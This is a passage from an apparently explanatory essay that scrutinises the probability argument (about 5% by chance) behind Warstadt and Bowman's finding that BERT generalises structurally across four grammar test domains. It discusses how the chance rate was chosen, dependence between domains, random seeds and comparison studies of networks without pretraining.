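The 1 in 4 in step 4 is different from the 25% score for random guessing, although both come from the four possible labellings. The argument is about a classifier that applies the same rule to every pair, and the 1 in 4 reflects chance in which rule it happened to learn. A classifier that guessed would label each pair independently and get about a quarter of them right, with practically no chance of scoring 99% on thousands of pairs.

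### Where 13/256 comes from

Four possible labellings in each of four domains give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. Assuming equal chances and independence, all 256 are equally likely, so the probability can be found by counting.

Only one combination matches the structural rule in all four domains. For a match in exactly three, one domain has to be the exception. There are four choices for that domain, and it can have any of the three labellings that do not match, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 combinations. The same calculation in terms of probabilities is:

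P(exactly three) = 4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) = 12/256

P(all four) = (1/4)⁴ = 1/256

P(at least three) = 12/256 + 1/256 = 13/256 ≈ 0.051

The 4 in the first line is the number of domains that could be the exception, (1/4)³ is the chance that three particular domains match, and 3/4 is the chance that the remaining one does not. The calculation includes the case of four matches because it gives a *tail probability*, the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed.

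The paper gives only the final figure of about 5%. The full distribution is:

| Domains that match by chance | Combinations | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 31.6% |
| 1 | 108 | 42.2% |
| 2 | 54 | 21.1% |
| 3 | 12 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4% |

On these assumptions, a learner that used only surface rules would match the structural rule in one domain out of four on average. The 5% estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions of equal chances and independence, and Warstadt and Bowman did not test either assumption.

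The number of test sentences and the number of restarts do not enter the calculation. Each domain counts once, as a match or not, so somebody has to decide what qualifies. Warstadt and Bowman count reflexives as a match even though some restarts got only half the pairs right. With a stricter standard that excluded reflexives, BERT would have two matches. The probability of at least two is (54 + 12 + 1)/256 = 67/256, or about 26%, which would hardly count against chance at all. (This figure is not in their paper.)

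### The authors' cautions

Warstadt and Bowman conclude that BERT "likely" acquires a structural bias. They say that other interpretations also fit their results and that the conclusion needs evidence from more domains.

They are even more cautious about human learning. If a network with weak initial biases can learn from text to prefer structural rules, children might not need an innate preference for them. But BERT learned from far more language than any child hears. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, put BERT's pretraining text at about 3.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Yang and colleagues estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of five.

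Warstadt and Bowman therefore called for experiments with less pretraining text. Warstadt and colleagues soon varied the amount of text for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, in a different set of sorting tasks. Their networks learned to represent linguistic features from relatively little text but needed much more before they relied on those features over surface ones. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words did so with some regularity.

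Warstadt and Bowman also point out that human languages generally lack linear rules. A network with human-like biases should therefore have trouble learning some linear rules even when the examples support them. Their four experiments did not test this, because the training examples were always consistent with a structural rule.

### The missing baseline

Warstadt and Bowman had no results on the same four tasks from networks without pretraining. They say their case would be stronger if such networks tended to choose the linear rule. If a network without pretraining also gave the structural answers, the templates or the network's design could explain BERT's scores, and pretraining might have contributed nothing.

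As a substitute, Warstadt and Bowman cite *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018), in which McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained networks to form questions in small artificial versions of English. Warstadt and Bowman report that five of the six network designs preferred the linear rule, but the results were more mixed. One design strongly preferred the main clause's auxiliary, three usually moved the first auxiliary, and the other two showed little preference for either and often began the question with an auxiliary that was not in the original sentence. The task also differed, because the networks had to write out the question and the rival rule was "first" instead of "last".

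Petty and Frank (2021) later came closer to the missing comparison in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*. They trained Transformers, the type of network BERT is, without any pretraining. In the question task, the median network chose the main clause's auxiliary in only 0.03% of test sentences. The Transformers also favoured linear rules when making present-tense verbs agree with their subjects and when working out what a reflexive pronoun referred to.

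Mueller and colleagues compared networks with and without pretraining. On English questions, two networks pretrained on English text, T5 and BART, moved the correct auxiliary in 87% and 96% of test sentences. A small Transformer trained from scratch did so in 7%. Versions of the pretrained networks with randomized settings also relied mainly on linear rules, so size or design is unlikely to explain the difference. But pretraining worked less well for a multilingual version of BART, which reached only 59%.

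These results support the claim that text can lead a network to prefer structural rules. They are weaker evidence about chance alignment in the BERT experiment, because the networks had to produce sentences or meanings instead of sorting sentences into two classes. A network without pretraining that fails to write a correct question might still pass Warstadt and Bowman's sorting test by using a surface rule like the one about *who* and *going*.

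## Is one in four the right chance for a single domain?

Warstadt and Bowman's 5% estimate depends on their assumption that a surface rule has a 1/4 chance of matching the structural rule in any one domain. If this chance rate is *p* and the domains are independent, the probability of at least three matches in four domains is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

which comes to 13/256 when *p* is 1/4. The answer is sensitive to *p*. Doubling the rate to 1/2 makes the result about six times as probable, and halving it to 1/8 makes it about a seventh as probable. Apart from the 1/4 and the 5%, the chance rates and probabilities below are not in the papers.

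### The principle of indifference

Treating the four labellings of a test pair as equally likely applies the *principle of indifference*, which assigns possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. The principle works well for a die, because its symmetry is a reason to treat the six faces alike, but it works badly when nothing settles what counts as one possibility. Suppose you know only that a neighbour has bought a pet. The probability that it is a cat is 1/2 if the possibilities are "a cat" and "some other animal", but 1/3 if they are "a cat", "a dog" and "something else", even though you know the same about the pet in both cases.

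The labellings of a test pair raise the same problem:

- With four possibilities (the match, its reverse, class A for both sentences, and class B for both), the chance of a match is 1/4.
- With three (the match, its reverse, and the same class for both), it is 1/3, and the probability of at least three matches rises to 11%.
- With two (a match or anything else), it is 1/2, and that probability is 31%.

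The 1/4 relies on the judgement that a classifier that has learned a general rule will treat pairs from the same template alike. Without that judgement, we could divide the possibilities much more finely, spreading probability evenly over every way of labelling a domain's whole test set. Each set has 10,000 sentences, or 5,000 pairs, so the chance of a perfect match would be (1/4)^5000, a silly estimate that is practically zero. Since the 1/4 already depends on a judgement about how classifiers behave, other facts about their behaviour should count as well.

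A thousand different surface rules could all put both sentences in class A, so having many possible rules does not make their answers evenly spread. The chance also depends on which rules a network tends to learn, and Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues later found that networks favour some surface cues over others.

### Training on pairs with opposite labels

In the training data, the two sentences of a pair always have opposite labels, so a rule that fits the data must depend on something that differs between them. A rule based only on whether a sentence contains a relative clause would not fit, for example, because both sentences contain one. The test pairs differ in much the same way as the training pairs: one sentence has *himself* where the other has *themselves*, or *sang* where the other has *sings*. A classifier that has learned to use such a difference may keep using it, and so put the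 two test sentences in opposite classes nearly every time.

Only two labellings would then be realistic, the match and its reverse. If they are equally likely, the chance rate is 1/2:

P(at least three) = 4 × (1/2)³ × (1/2) + (1/2)⁴ = 5/16 ≈ 31%

A coincidence that happens nearly one time in three hardly needs a special explanation.

Most of the linear rules in the experiment separate every training pair but fail to separate the test pairs.

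| Domain | Linear rule | Its labels for the test pair |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The fronted auxiliary is the last one | The reverse of the structural labels |
| Reflexive pronouns | A matching noun phrase comes before the pronoun | Class A for both |
| Polarity items | The negative word comes before the polarity item | Class A for both |
| Tense | The first verb is in the past tense | Class A for both |

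In the tense domain, the first verb of a training sentence is *sang* or *sings*, so the linear rule gives different answers for the two. The first verb of both test sentences is *praised*, so the rule gives them the same answer.

These four rules can never match the structural rule, because Warstadt and Bowman built the test sentences to separate them from it. The more often a classifier learns one of them, the lower the chance of an accidental match. Suppose it learns the listed linear rule half the time, and otherwise learns a surface rule that is equally likely to produce any of the four labellings. The chance of a match is then 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8. If the other surface rules always give the two sentences in a pair different labels, with either order equally likely, the chance is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.

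BERT's behaviour gives a little evidence about which of these is more realistic. Warstadt and Bowman report that none of their 80 classifiers consistently followed the listed linear rule. In three domains, a structural bias would explain this equally well. The polarity domain is more informative because BERT did not learn the English rule there. The six restarts that labelled the polarity pairs consistently all split them, in the reverse direction. But BERT does not always split pairs, since the weaker reflexive restarts tended to put both sentences in class A for about half of them. Six restarts on one template are weak evidence, but they favour a rate above 1/4 over one below it.

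### Counting the polarity result as structural

The six consistent polarity restarts may have followed a structural rule that English lacks, "accept a sentence if the polarity item is in the main clause". Someone who believes this could say that BERT made a structural generalisation in all four domains rather than three, which sounds much more impressive.

But this claim widens the target. If a wrong structural rule counts as a success for polarity items, it would have counted in the other domains too. In the question domain, for instance, "front the auxiliary of the most deeply nested clause outside the subject" is a structural rule that fits the training sentences and reverses the labels of the test pair. Two of the four labellings then count as structural in each domain, so the chance rate is 2/4, and the probability of four successes is

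(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 6.25%

The case against chance is therefore slightly weaker than it was with three successes and a narrow target, despite the extra success. Widening the target only for polarity items would give (1/4)³ × 1/2, or 0.8%, but it would relax the standard in the one domain where BERT had failed to meet it.

### Counting matches in networks without pretraining

Instead of choosing among divisions, one can train learners that probably lack a structural bias and count how often they match the structural rule anyway. McCoy and colleagues trained many such networks for their 2020 paper.

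Each network had an encoder that read a sentence one word at a time and a decoder that wrote the output one word at a time. McCoy and colleagues varied the recurrent unit, which updates the network's internal state after each word, and *attention*, which lets the decoder use the encoder's state at every word of the sentence and not only at the end. They used three common recurrent units (SRN, GRU and LSTM) and three attention options (no attention, attention based on location, and attention based on both location and content). They trained each of the nine resulting architectures 100 times with different random initialisations.

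A small grammar with a 75-word vocabulary generated 100,000 training examples for each task. In the question task, the network either copied a statement or turned it into a question, depending on a marker at the end. Statements like "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" appeared only among the copying examples, so the network never had to turn one into a question until the test. McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each test question, because most networks rarely got the whole question right.

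The second task, *tense reinflection*, was to turn a past-tense sentence such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The structural rule gives *swims*, and the nearest-noun rule gives *swim*.

The SRN without attention failed even on new sentences of the training type, so its answers to the harder sentences are uninformative. The table gives the median score of the other eight architectures and of a network built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence.

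| Architecture | Questions: fronts the main clause's auxiliary | Tense: verb agrees with its subject |
|---|---|---|
| SRN, attention by location | 43% | 0% |
| SRN, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by location | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, attention by content | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| LSTM, attention by location | 5% | 0% |
| LSTM, attention by content | 1% | 0% |
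| Tree-based | 99% | 94% |

Two of the eight sequential architectures preferred the structural rule for questions, and none did for tense. Another, the SRN with attention by location, nearly tied on questions, fronting the main clause's auxiliary 43% of the time and the first auxiliary 45%. Only the tree-based network preferred the structural rule in both tasks. Its success depended on the correct trees, since its medians fell to 5% and 7% when McCoy and colleagues gave it trees of one uniform shape instead.

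### From the counts to a chance rate

For questions alone, two in eight is 1/4, the very rate that Warstadt and Bowman assumed. Pooling the two tasks gives 2 in 16, or 1/8, and

P(at least three) = 4 × (1/8)³ × (7/8) + (1/8)⁴ = 29/4096 ≈ 0.7%

This assumes the same rate for every domain, although the two tasks plainly differ. If anything, the assumption makes BERT's result look less surprising than it should. When domains are independent and their average rate is at most 1/2, unequal rates can only make three or more matches less likely than equal rates with the same average. For example, with rates of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which average 1/4, the probability is 3.9%, compared with 5.1% when all four rates are 1/4.

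The true rate for tense could be above zero even though none of the eight architectures matched. If each had an independent chance *p* of matching, the chance of eight failures would be (1 − p)⁸. At a rate of 1/4, that is 10%, which would not be very surprising. It falls to 5% at a rate of about 31%, where the chance of at least three matches in four domains is about 9%. A rate of 1/2 fits much worse, because the chance of eight failures would be only 1 in 256.

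The 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues yields another estimate. Its six architectures used the same three recurrent units with and without attention, and only the GRU with attention preferred the structural rule for questions. A rate of 1/6 gives

P(at least three) = 4 × (1/6)³ × (5/6) + (1/6)⁴ = 21/1296 ≈ 1.6%

Even that one success depends on scoring only the first word. Forming the question takes two steps, putting the right auxiliary at the front and removing it from its old place. The GRU with attention did both correctly in only 3% of its outputs. In 24%, it fronted the main clause's auxiliary but removed the other one, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim?" Children learning English do not make this mistake, and it does not fit the structural rule. If a match required most whole questions to be correct, none of the six architectures would qualify, because the best got only about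 13% exactly right.

The rate also depends on the domain. Petty and Frank had networks negate sentences, where the structural rule puts *not* in the main clause and the linear rule puts it in the first clause. Every type of network they tried almost always followed the linear rule. But when the task was to identify whom a reflexive pronoun refers to, the LSTM without attention gave the structural answer 65.8% of the time.

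### Why architectures are not a random sample

Pollsters can estimate a country's views from a small sample because they choose people at random. Researchers instead choose network architectures that are popular or that help answer their questions, and many of these architectures are closely related. The eight usable architectures in the 2020 study contain only three kinds of recurrent unit, so they provide less evidence than eight unrelated learners would.

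Small changes to a design can also change the count. A GRU keeps the numbers in its internal state between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's state has no such limit. McCoy and colleagues built an LSTM with the limit and a GRU without it, both with attention by location. The LSTM's median on questions rose from 5% to 43%, and the GRU's fell from 78% to 54%. Including these two variants would change the count from two in eight to three in ten, although the limit has no obvious connection to grammar.

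The way a network learns matters at least as much. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers from scratch on five tasks: English questions, German questions, passives, tense reinflection and a simpler agreement task. Networks trained by *language modelling*, which means predicting every word of the input and the output in turn, generalised structurally in all five, though less reliably in some. Other kinds of training often failed. In classification, the kind closest to Warstadt and Bowman's method, no run scored 100% on the structural test of any task. An estimate from the language-modelling networks would be close to 1, and one from the classifiers would be far lower.

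DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, tested Transformers with an added component for handling nested structure, and trained a plain Transformer without pretraining for comparison. The plain Transformer preferred the structural rule for German questions and English passives, and the linear rule for tense. For English questions, it preferred the structural rule if only the first word of the output counted, and the linear rule if the whole output did. Judged by the first word, it matched the structural rule in three domains out of four, as BERT had. If those matches were accidental, they would suggest a chance of 3/4 per domain, and a result like BERT's would have a probability of 74%.

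The plain Transformer's successes may not have been accidental, however. It learned by language modelling, and Ahuja and colleagues argue that language modelling itself gives networks a bias towards structure. If they are right, the plain Transformer should not be in a sample of learners without that bias. The counting method has this problem more generally. Researchers usually decide that a network lacks a structural bias because it fails structural tests, and a sample chosen this way will make accidental success look rare. Adding networks that succeeded may bring in some that have the bias, which makes accidental success look too common.

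The way a test is built can also produce matches, which is why DuSell and Cotterell left German passives out of their main results. In the training sentences, the second noun phrase was always an accusative direct object, so "move the second noun phrase" was meant to be the rival linear rule. In the test sentences, the second noun phrase followed a preposition and was in the dative, so it no longer looked like the phrases the network had learned to move. A network could avoid the linear answer by moving only accusative phrases. The plain Transformer strongly preferred the structural answer on this test, but DuSell and Cotterell warn that such scores may be spuriously high.

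Yang and colleagues reviewed the work on question formation and concluded that the results are mixed and the designs too varied to compare directly. Adding up successes and failures across these studies would therefore not produce a meaningful rate.

### Training data and random seeds

Even a single architecture may have no fixed rate. In the 2025 version of their study, Qin and colleagues trained the same Transformer from 50 random seeds on each of several mixtures of data. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting settings. The mixtures for the question task all contained the same 50,000 question examples, which fitted both rules, and differed only in the statements that the network had to copy.

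Some of these statements were *centre-embedded*, with a relative clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Others were *right-branching*, with any extra clause at the end. When all the copied statements were right-branching, none of the 50 seeds produced a network that learned the structural rule for questions. When all were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule. Qin and colleagues explain that the number of words between the subject and its verb varies in centre-embedded sentences, so a tree is a more efficient way to keep track of them than word order.

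They also followed each network's accuracy during training. On every mixture, the runs that became stable ended at either 0% or 100% on the structural test. The mixture affected how many runs became stable and which rule they adopted. With 10% right-branching statements, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100%, although they differed only in the seed.

A network's rate of matching the structural rule may therefore be near 0 with one data set, near 1 with another, and in between with a third. BERT's results on questions look like the second case, because all 20 restarts matched the rule. If each restart had an independent 1 in 4 chance of matching, the probability of 20 matches would be less than one in a trillion. Something common to all the restarts, such as the template or BERT's pretraining, must have determined the outcome.

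The 1/4 therefore has to refer to the choice of domain and template. It is the share of domains a tester might have picked in which a BERT that followed surface rules would happen to match the structural rule's answers. Measuring that share would take many domains and a network known to follow surface rules in all of them. The counts from McCoy and colleagues' two studies suggest 1/4 or less, but they come from networks that were quite unlike BERT and had to write out sentences. The argument about opposite labels concerns the sorting task itself and suggests a rate closer to 1/2. A rate of 1/4 is a reasonable guess between them, but any rate from 1/8 to 1/2 is defensible, and across that range the probability of BERT's result goes from under 1% to 31%.

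| Chance rate in one domain | Basis for the rate | At least three of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | Two in 16 across questions and tense (McCoy and colleagues, 2020) | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 1/6 | One in six for questions (McCoy and colleagues, 2018) | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 1/4 | Four equally likely labellings; also two in eight for questions in 2020 | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| About 0.31 | Highest rate at which none in eight still has a 5% chance | 9.3% | 1.0% |
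| 1/3 | Match, reverse or same label, all equally likely | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| 1/2 | Classifier always splits the pair, or two labellings count as structural | 31.3% | 6.25% |
| 3/4 | Plain Transformer, by the lenient measure (DuSell and Cotterell) | 73.8% | 31.6% |

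## Are the test domains independent of each other?

The 5% estimate also assumes that accidental matches in the four domains are independent. Warstadt and Bowman call the domains "unrelated", which is more or less true of them as topics in English grammar, but they built all four tests with the same software and gave them all to the same BERT. Apart from their 5%, the probabilities of chance matches below are not from the papers.

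### Independence given the chance hypothesis

Two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. The 5% estimate requires this only on the supposition that BERT has no structural bias and follows surface rules:

P(match in A and B, given no bias) = P(match in A, given no bias) × P(match in B, given no bias)

Without that supposition, matches should be correlated. Suppose BERT has a 50% chance of having a structural bias, and that it matches the structural rule in 90% of domains with the bias and 25% without it. Before any test, the probability of a match in a given domain is 57.5%. After one match, the probability of a match in the next domain is 76%, because the first match is evidence of a bias. The domains are still independent under each hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains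 that Hans Reichenbach described a common cause like this bias as *screening off* its effects from each other, meaning that once we know whether the cause is present, one effect tells us nothing more about the other.

Qin and colleagues found a common cause that is harmless in this sense, since centre-embedded sentences pushed their networks towards the structural rule for both questions and tense. When only 5% of the tense examples were centre-embedded, most of the 50 seeds did no better than guessing, but at 50% most generalised structurally. Networks trained on similar text would therefore tend to succeed at both tasks together, as one would expect if that text gives them a structural bias.

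Even without a structural bias, something else could make surface rules match the structural rule in several domains at once, and the 5% would then be unreliable. This can happen even when the domains cover different subject matter. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish *ontic* independence, where lines of evidence rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, from *probabilistic* independence, and argue that ontic independence is not enough to justify an argument from agreement. Reflexive pronouns and yes-no questions may be ontically independent because they are different parts of grammar, but multiplying the chances of a match in each requires probabilistic independence.

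### What the four tests have in common

- Every classifier in every domain started from the same pretrained copy of BERT-Large.
- One program generated all the sentences from one vocabulary, so an oddity in how it combines words could recur in all four domains.
- Every example that Warstadt and Bowman print contains a relative clause, and in the training examples it always belongs to the subject.
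- Questions and tense use the same reordering. The relative clause belongs to the subject in training and to the object in the test.
- Reflexives and polarity items use the same precedence design. The linear rule in both is that one expression has to come before another.

The shared reordering lets one surface cue, the word directly after *who*, work in two domains. In the question examples, this word is *is* in the acceptable sentences and *going* in the unacceptable ones. In the tense examples, it is *sang* in class A and *sings* in class B. Both patterns hold in training and test. A classifier that used only this word would give the structural answer in both domains without representing clauses. The classifiers for the two domains were trained separately, but both could have learned to use this cue if pretraining had made the word after *who* especially easy to use. Warstadt and Bowman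 considered one version of the cue for questions, an auxiliary next to *who*, and added sentences to defeat it, but a classifier could still reject forms like *going* in that position. They do not discuss the cue for tense, though the full datasets may contain sentences that defeat it there.

If questions and tense always match together, with probability 1/4, and the other two domains remain independent, BERT needs that pair and at least one of the others:

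P(at least three) = 1/4 × (1 − (3/4)²) = 7/64 ≈ 10.9%

That is about double the original estimate, from a link between just two domains.

A shared cue can also make matches less likely to occur together. For polarity items, classifiers that rely on the nearest candidate might accept *any* only within two words after the negative word, which gives the structural answer for all four example sentences. For reflexives, they would check whether the pronoun agrees with the nearest noun before it. This rule fits the training pair but reverses the test labels, because the nearest noun in "The boy that loves ladies talks to himself" is *ladies*. If reflexives and polarity items could never match together, and each still had a 1/4 chance, one of them would match half the time. The probability of at least three matches would then fall to 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 3.1%.

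We therefore can't tell whether 5% is too low or too high just from knowing that the domains are linked. But the domains share a sentence generator and a network, so a cue that is easy for BERT to learn could help in several of them, which is reason to suspect that 5% is too low.

### How much dependence matters

If the four domains were fully dependent, a BERT that follows the surface rule would match in all of them or in none. The probability of at least three matches would then be 1/4, the chance of a match in one domain. But BERT matched in three domains and failed in the fourth, so the domains are not fully dependent. Under partial dependence, the probability can be higher than 1/4. It cannot exceed 1/3, however the domains are linked, because a 1/4 chance in each of four domains gives an average of one match, and three or more matches can therefore occur at most a third of the time.

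A *beta-binomial model* covers the cases between independence and full dependence. It works like a bag that starts with one ticket marked "match" and three marked "miss". For each domain, someone draws a ticket, then returns it with another of the same kind. The chance of a match in the first domain is 1/4. After one match, two of the five tickets are marked "match", so the chance in the next domain is 2/5. After one miss, it is 1/5. If the earlier results are unknown, the chance in every domain is still 1/4.

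The same probabilities arise in another way, which gives the model its name. Suppose an accidental match has the same unknown probability *p* in all four domains, because *p* depends on things they share, such as how many usable cues the generator leaves in its sentences. Given *p*, the domains are independent, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. A *beta distribution* describes the uncertainty about *p*. The beta distribution that corresponds to the bag has a mean of 1/4, and under it there is a 1/8 probability that *p* is above 1/2.

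The correlation between any two domains in this model is 0.2. It can be calculated from the chance that both match, which is 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10, compared with 1/16 under independence:

correlation = (1/10 − 1/16) ÷ (1/4 × 3/4) = 0.2

The chance of BERT's result follows from the tickets:

P(all four) = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 = 1/35

P(exactly three) = 4 × (1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 3/7) = 3/35

P(at least three) = 4/35 ≈ 11.4%

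The 3/7 is the chance of a miss after three matches, and the 4 is the number of domains where the miss could occur. The order does not affect the probability.

| Correlation between domains | Exactly three of four | At least three of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 18.3% |
| 1 (full dependence) | 0% | 25% |

A fairly weak correlation can thus double the estimate. The effect is greater when accidental matches are rarer. A correlation of 0.2 raises the probability of at least three matches from 0.7% to 3.9% when the chance rate is 1/8, but only from 31% to 37% when the rate is 1/2.

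Dependence also limits how much evidence further domains of the same kind can add. If ten domains are independent, the probability that all ten match by accident is about one in a million. In the model with a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 in 286, because each match makes it more likely that something common to all the tests is producing the matches. Warstadt and Bowman ask for evidence from more domains, which would be much stronger if other people wrote the sentences without using the same templates.

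Nobody has measured the correlation for these four domains, so 0.2 is only an illustration. The exact value matters less than the idea that domains can be partly dependent. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises an earlier mathematical treatment of varied evidence for considering only full independence and full dependence. He also objects to its assumption that unreliable sources give random answers, since they may be systematically biased. A classifier that follows a surface rule is biased in this way, because its wrong answers have a consistent cause.

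D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, fine-tuned five separately pretrained copies of BERT-Large 20 times each to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gave the 100 resulting classifiers a set of harder tests. Correlations between scores on different tests ranged from about −0.3 to 0.5, and many were close to zero. Correlations between two versions of the same test, with sentences from different genres, reached about 0.8 in some cases. These figures describe how scores vary together across random seeds, so they cannot simply replace the 0.2. But they suggest that how testers construct two tests strongly affects how closely the results are correlated.

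### Twenty restarts of one network

The 20 restarts in each domain use the same pretrained network, training sentences and test sentences, so they are not independent repetitions of the experiment. Anything in the network or the sentences that favours a surface rule favours it in all 20 restarts.

However, restarts of the same network can behave very differently on some tests. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on the same sentence-inference task, varying only the classifier's starting state and the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% when they had to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Restarts therefore show how consistently one pretrained network,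 trained on one set of examples, learns the same rule, but not whether another pretrained BERT would learn it too.

How much that limits them depends on how much pretrained networks differ. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small Transformers from different random seeds on statements about the geometry of a set of cities, such as the distance between two of them. They fine-tuned each network on a new kind of angle problem. Each training problem used cities from a single region, and the test problems mixed regions. The networks had nearly equal pretraining scores, but test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in the results.

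A standard formula for clustered samples converts that share into an effective number of independent trials:

effective number = 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.736) ≈ 1.3

If the same share applied to BERT, 20 restarts of one network would estimate the average result of BERT's pretraining procedure about as well as 1.3 networks fine-tuned once each. Unlimited restarts would be equivalent to only 1.4 networks. Angle problems are very different from English grammar, so the share could be quite different for Warstadt and Bowman's tasks. However, D'Amour and colleagues found systematic differences between their five BERT-Large networks on most of the harder language tests, and concluded that a result on such a test describes an individual network, not its design.

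To help with this problem, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERTs in *The MultiBERTs*. All are of the smaller size, and they differ only in their initial settings and the order of their pretraining data. In one demonstration, the researchers measured how closely a system's pronoun errors followed the actual gender balance of occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 networks, although their overall accuracy hardly varied. A researcher who tested only one network could have reported severe gender bias or almost none, depending on which one they used.

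Running Warstadt and Bowman's four tests on all 25 networks would show whether their result is typical of BERT or specific to one copy. It would also show whether the networks that match in one domain tend to match in the others, which can't be learned from a single network. Separate pretraining makes the networks more independent, but it doesn't make the domains more independent, because all 25 networks would be given the same sentences and a cue in the templates could mislead every one of them.

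A claim that BERT has a structural bias generalises over both networks and domains, so its uncertainty should reflect variation in both. Leaving one out can make the evidence look stronger than it is, as Sellam and colleagues found when they compared two methods of reducing gender bias, with 25 networks for each method and a test covering 60 occupations. The difference between the methods had a *p*-value of 0.005 when they allowed only for variation between networks, and 0.053 when they allowed only for variation between occupations. Allowing for both raised it to 0.132, which is weak evidence at best.

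Random seeds can also link results across domains. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, 2020) fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four language tasks and found that some starting weights for the classifier did well on all four. Reusing the same 20 seeds in every domain may therefore produce correlated results, even if the classifiers are trained separately.

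### Networks that fail every test together

A study of images gives a clear example of linked results. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks to decide whether two objects in a picture were the same or different. They fine-tuned their most successful network, a Transformer pretrained on images with captions, on pairs of random squiggles, then tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Its median accuracy over five seeds was above 95% on all three.

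One of the five seeds did much worse on all three new tests. The same happened to two of the five seeds when Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet, a different type of network, on handwritten characters. Only the order of the training examples differed between seeds. If exactly one seed in five did badly on each test and the tests were unrelated, the same seed would do badly on all three only 1 time in 25. For two bad seeds in five, the figure is 1 in 100. These two results were the most striking from eight combinations of network and training set, so the odds somewhat overstate the case, but the results on the three tests are evidently linked.

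In all four sets of pictures, two objects counted as the same only if they were identical pixel for pixel. A network could therefore pass every test by comparing small patches of pixels, and a seed that didn't learn to do this could fail every one. The natural explanation is that the good seeds learned what "same" means and the bad ones did not, but we can't tell from this pattern whether they learned that or only the surface cue.

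Tartaglini and colleagues recognised this possibility and tested the networks on realistic images of three-dimensional objects, where two views of the same object differ in rotation and lighting. The Transformers still reached a median accuracy of 80–90% with no further training, so pixel matching cannot be the whole explanation. But when the "different" pictures showed an object beside its own mirror image, median accuracy fell from 97.7% to 51.6% for characters and from 96.7% to 51.8% for photographs, because the networks labelled nearly everything "same". These results suggested an explanation between the two accounts, and Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the networks apply a "fuzzy" threshold of similarity.

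One could call this a loose concept of sameness or a cue that usually goes with sameness, but either way it differs from the rule that defined the correct answers. The three original tests could not separate it from that rule because they did not pair objects with their mirror images. Linked successes and failures are good evidence that the tests depend on something in common, but it may not be the rule the tester had in mind. The absence of a link would also be informative. For example, the networks of McCoy, Frank and Linzen that formed questions structurally but failed on tense cannot have had a rule or cue that worked for both.

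### Choosing and dropping domains

Every calculation so far assumes that the tester fixed the list of domains before seeing any results. Warstadt and Bowman doubted the polarity domain after seeing its result, but they still counted it as a failure. If they had dropped it, BERT would have matched in three domains out of three, and the probability of that happening by chance would have appeared to be (1/4)³ = 1/64, or 1.6%.

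The 1.6% figure would be too low if the tester would have found a reason to drop whichever single domain failed. The tester would then report three out of three when exactly three of the four domains matched, and four out of four when all of them did. The probability of a perfect record would be 12/256 + 1/256, the same 5.1% as before. The 1.6% would be correct only if the tester had decided in advance to exclude polarity items. Warstadt and Bowman could have done that, because psychologists had already described the polarity illusion. But even a good reason for the exclusion doesn't justify the lower figure if it was found after the failure, because nobody would have looked for it after a success.

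Picking the best results from a longer list has a larger effect. With independent domains and a chance rate of 1/4, a tester who tries six domains and reports the best four will have at least three matches 16.9% of the time. If the tester tries eight domains, this rises to 32.1%. Nothing suggests that Warstadt and Bowman did this, but the same distortion can arise even if no one selects results this way, when several groups each test a few domains and mostly the successes are published.

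Domains can legitimately be chosen for the rival explanations they would rule out. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues that probabilistic independence fails to capture the diversity that matters when a result holds up under different methods, and he prefers an account based on eliminating rival explanations. On that view, a useful addition to the BERT experiment could come from a nearby part of grammar. A tense test with sentences like "The critic praised a lady who the singer admired" would be enough, because the word after *who* is now *the*, whatever the tense of the verb.

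## What a five per cent coincidence does and does not show

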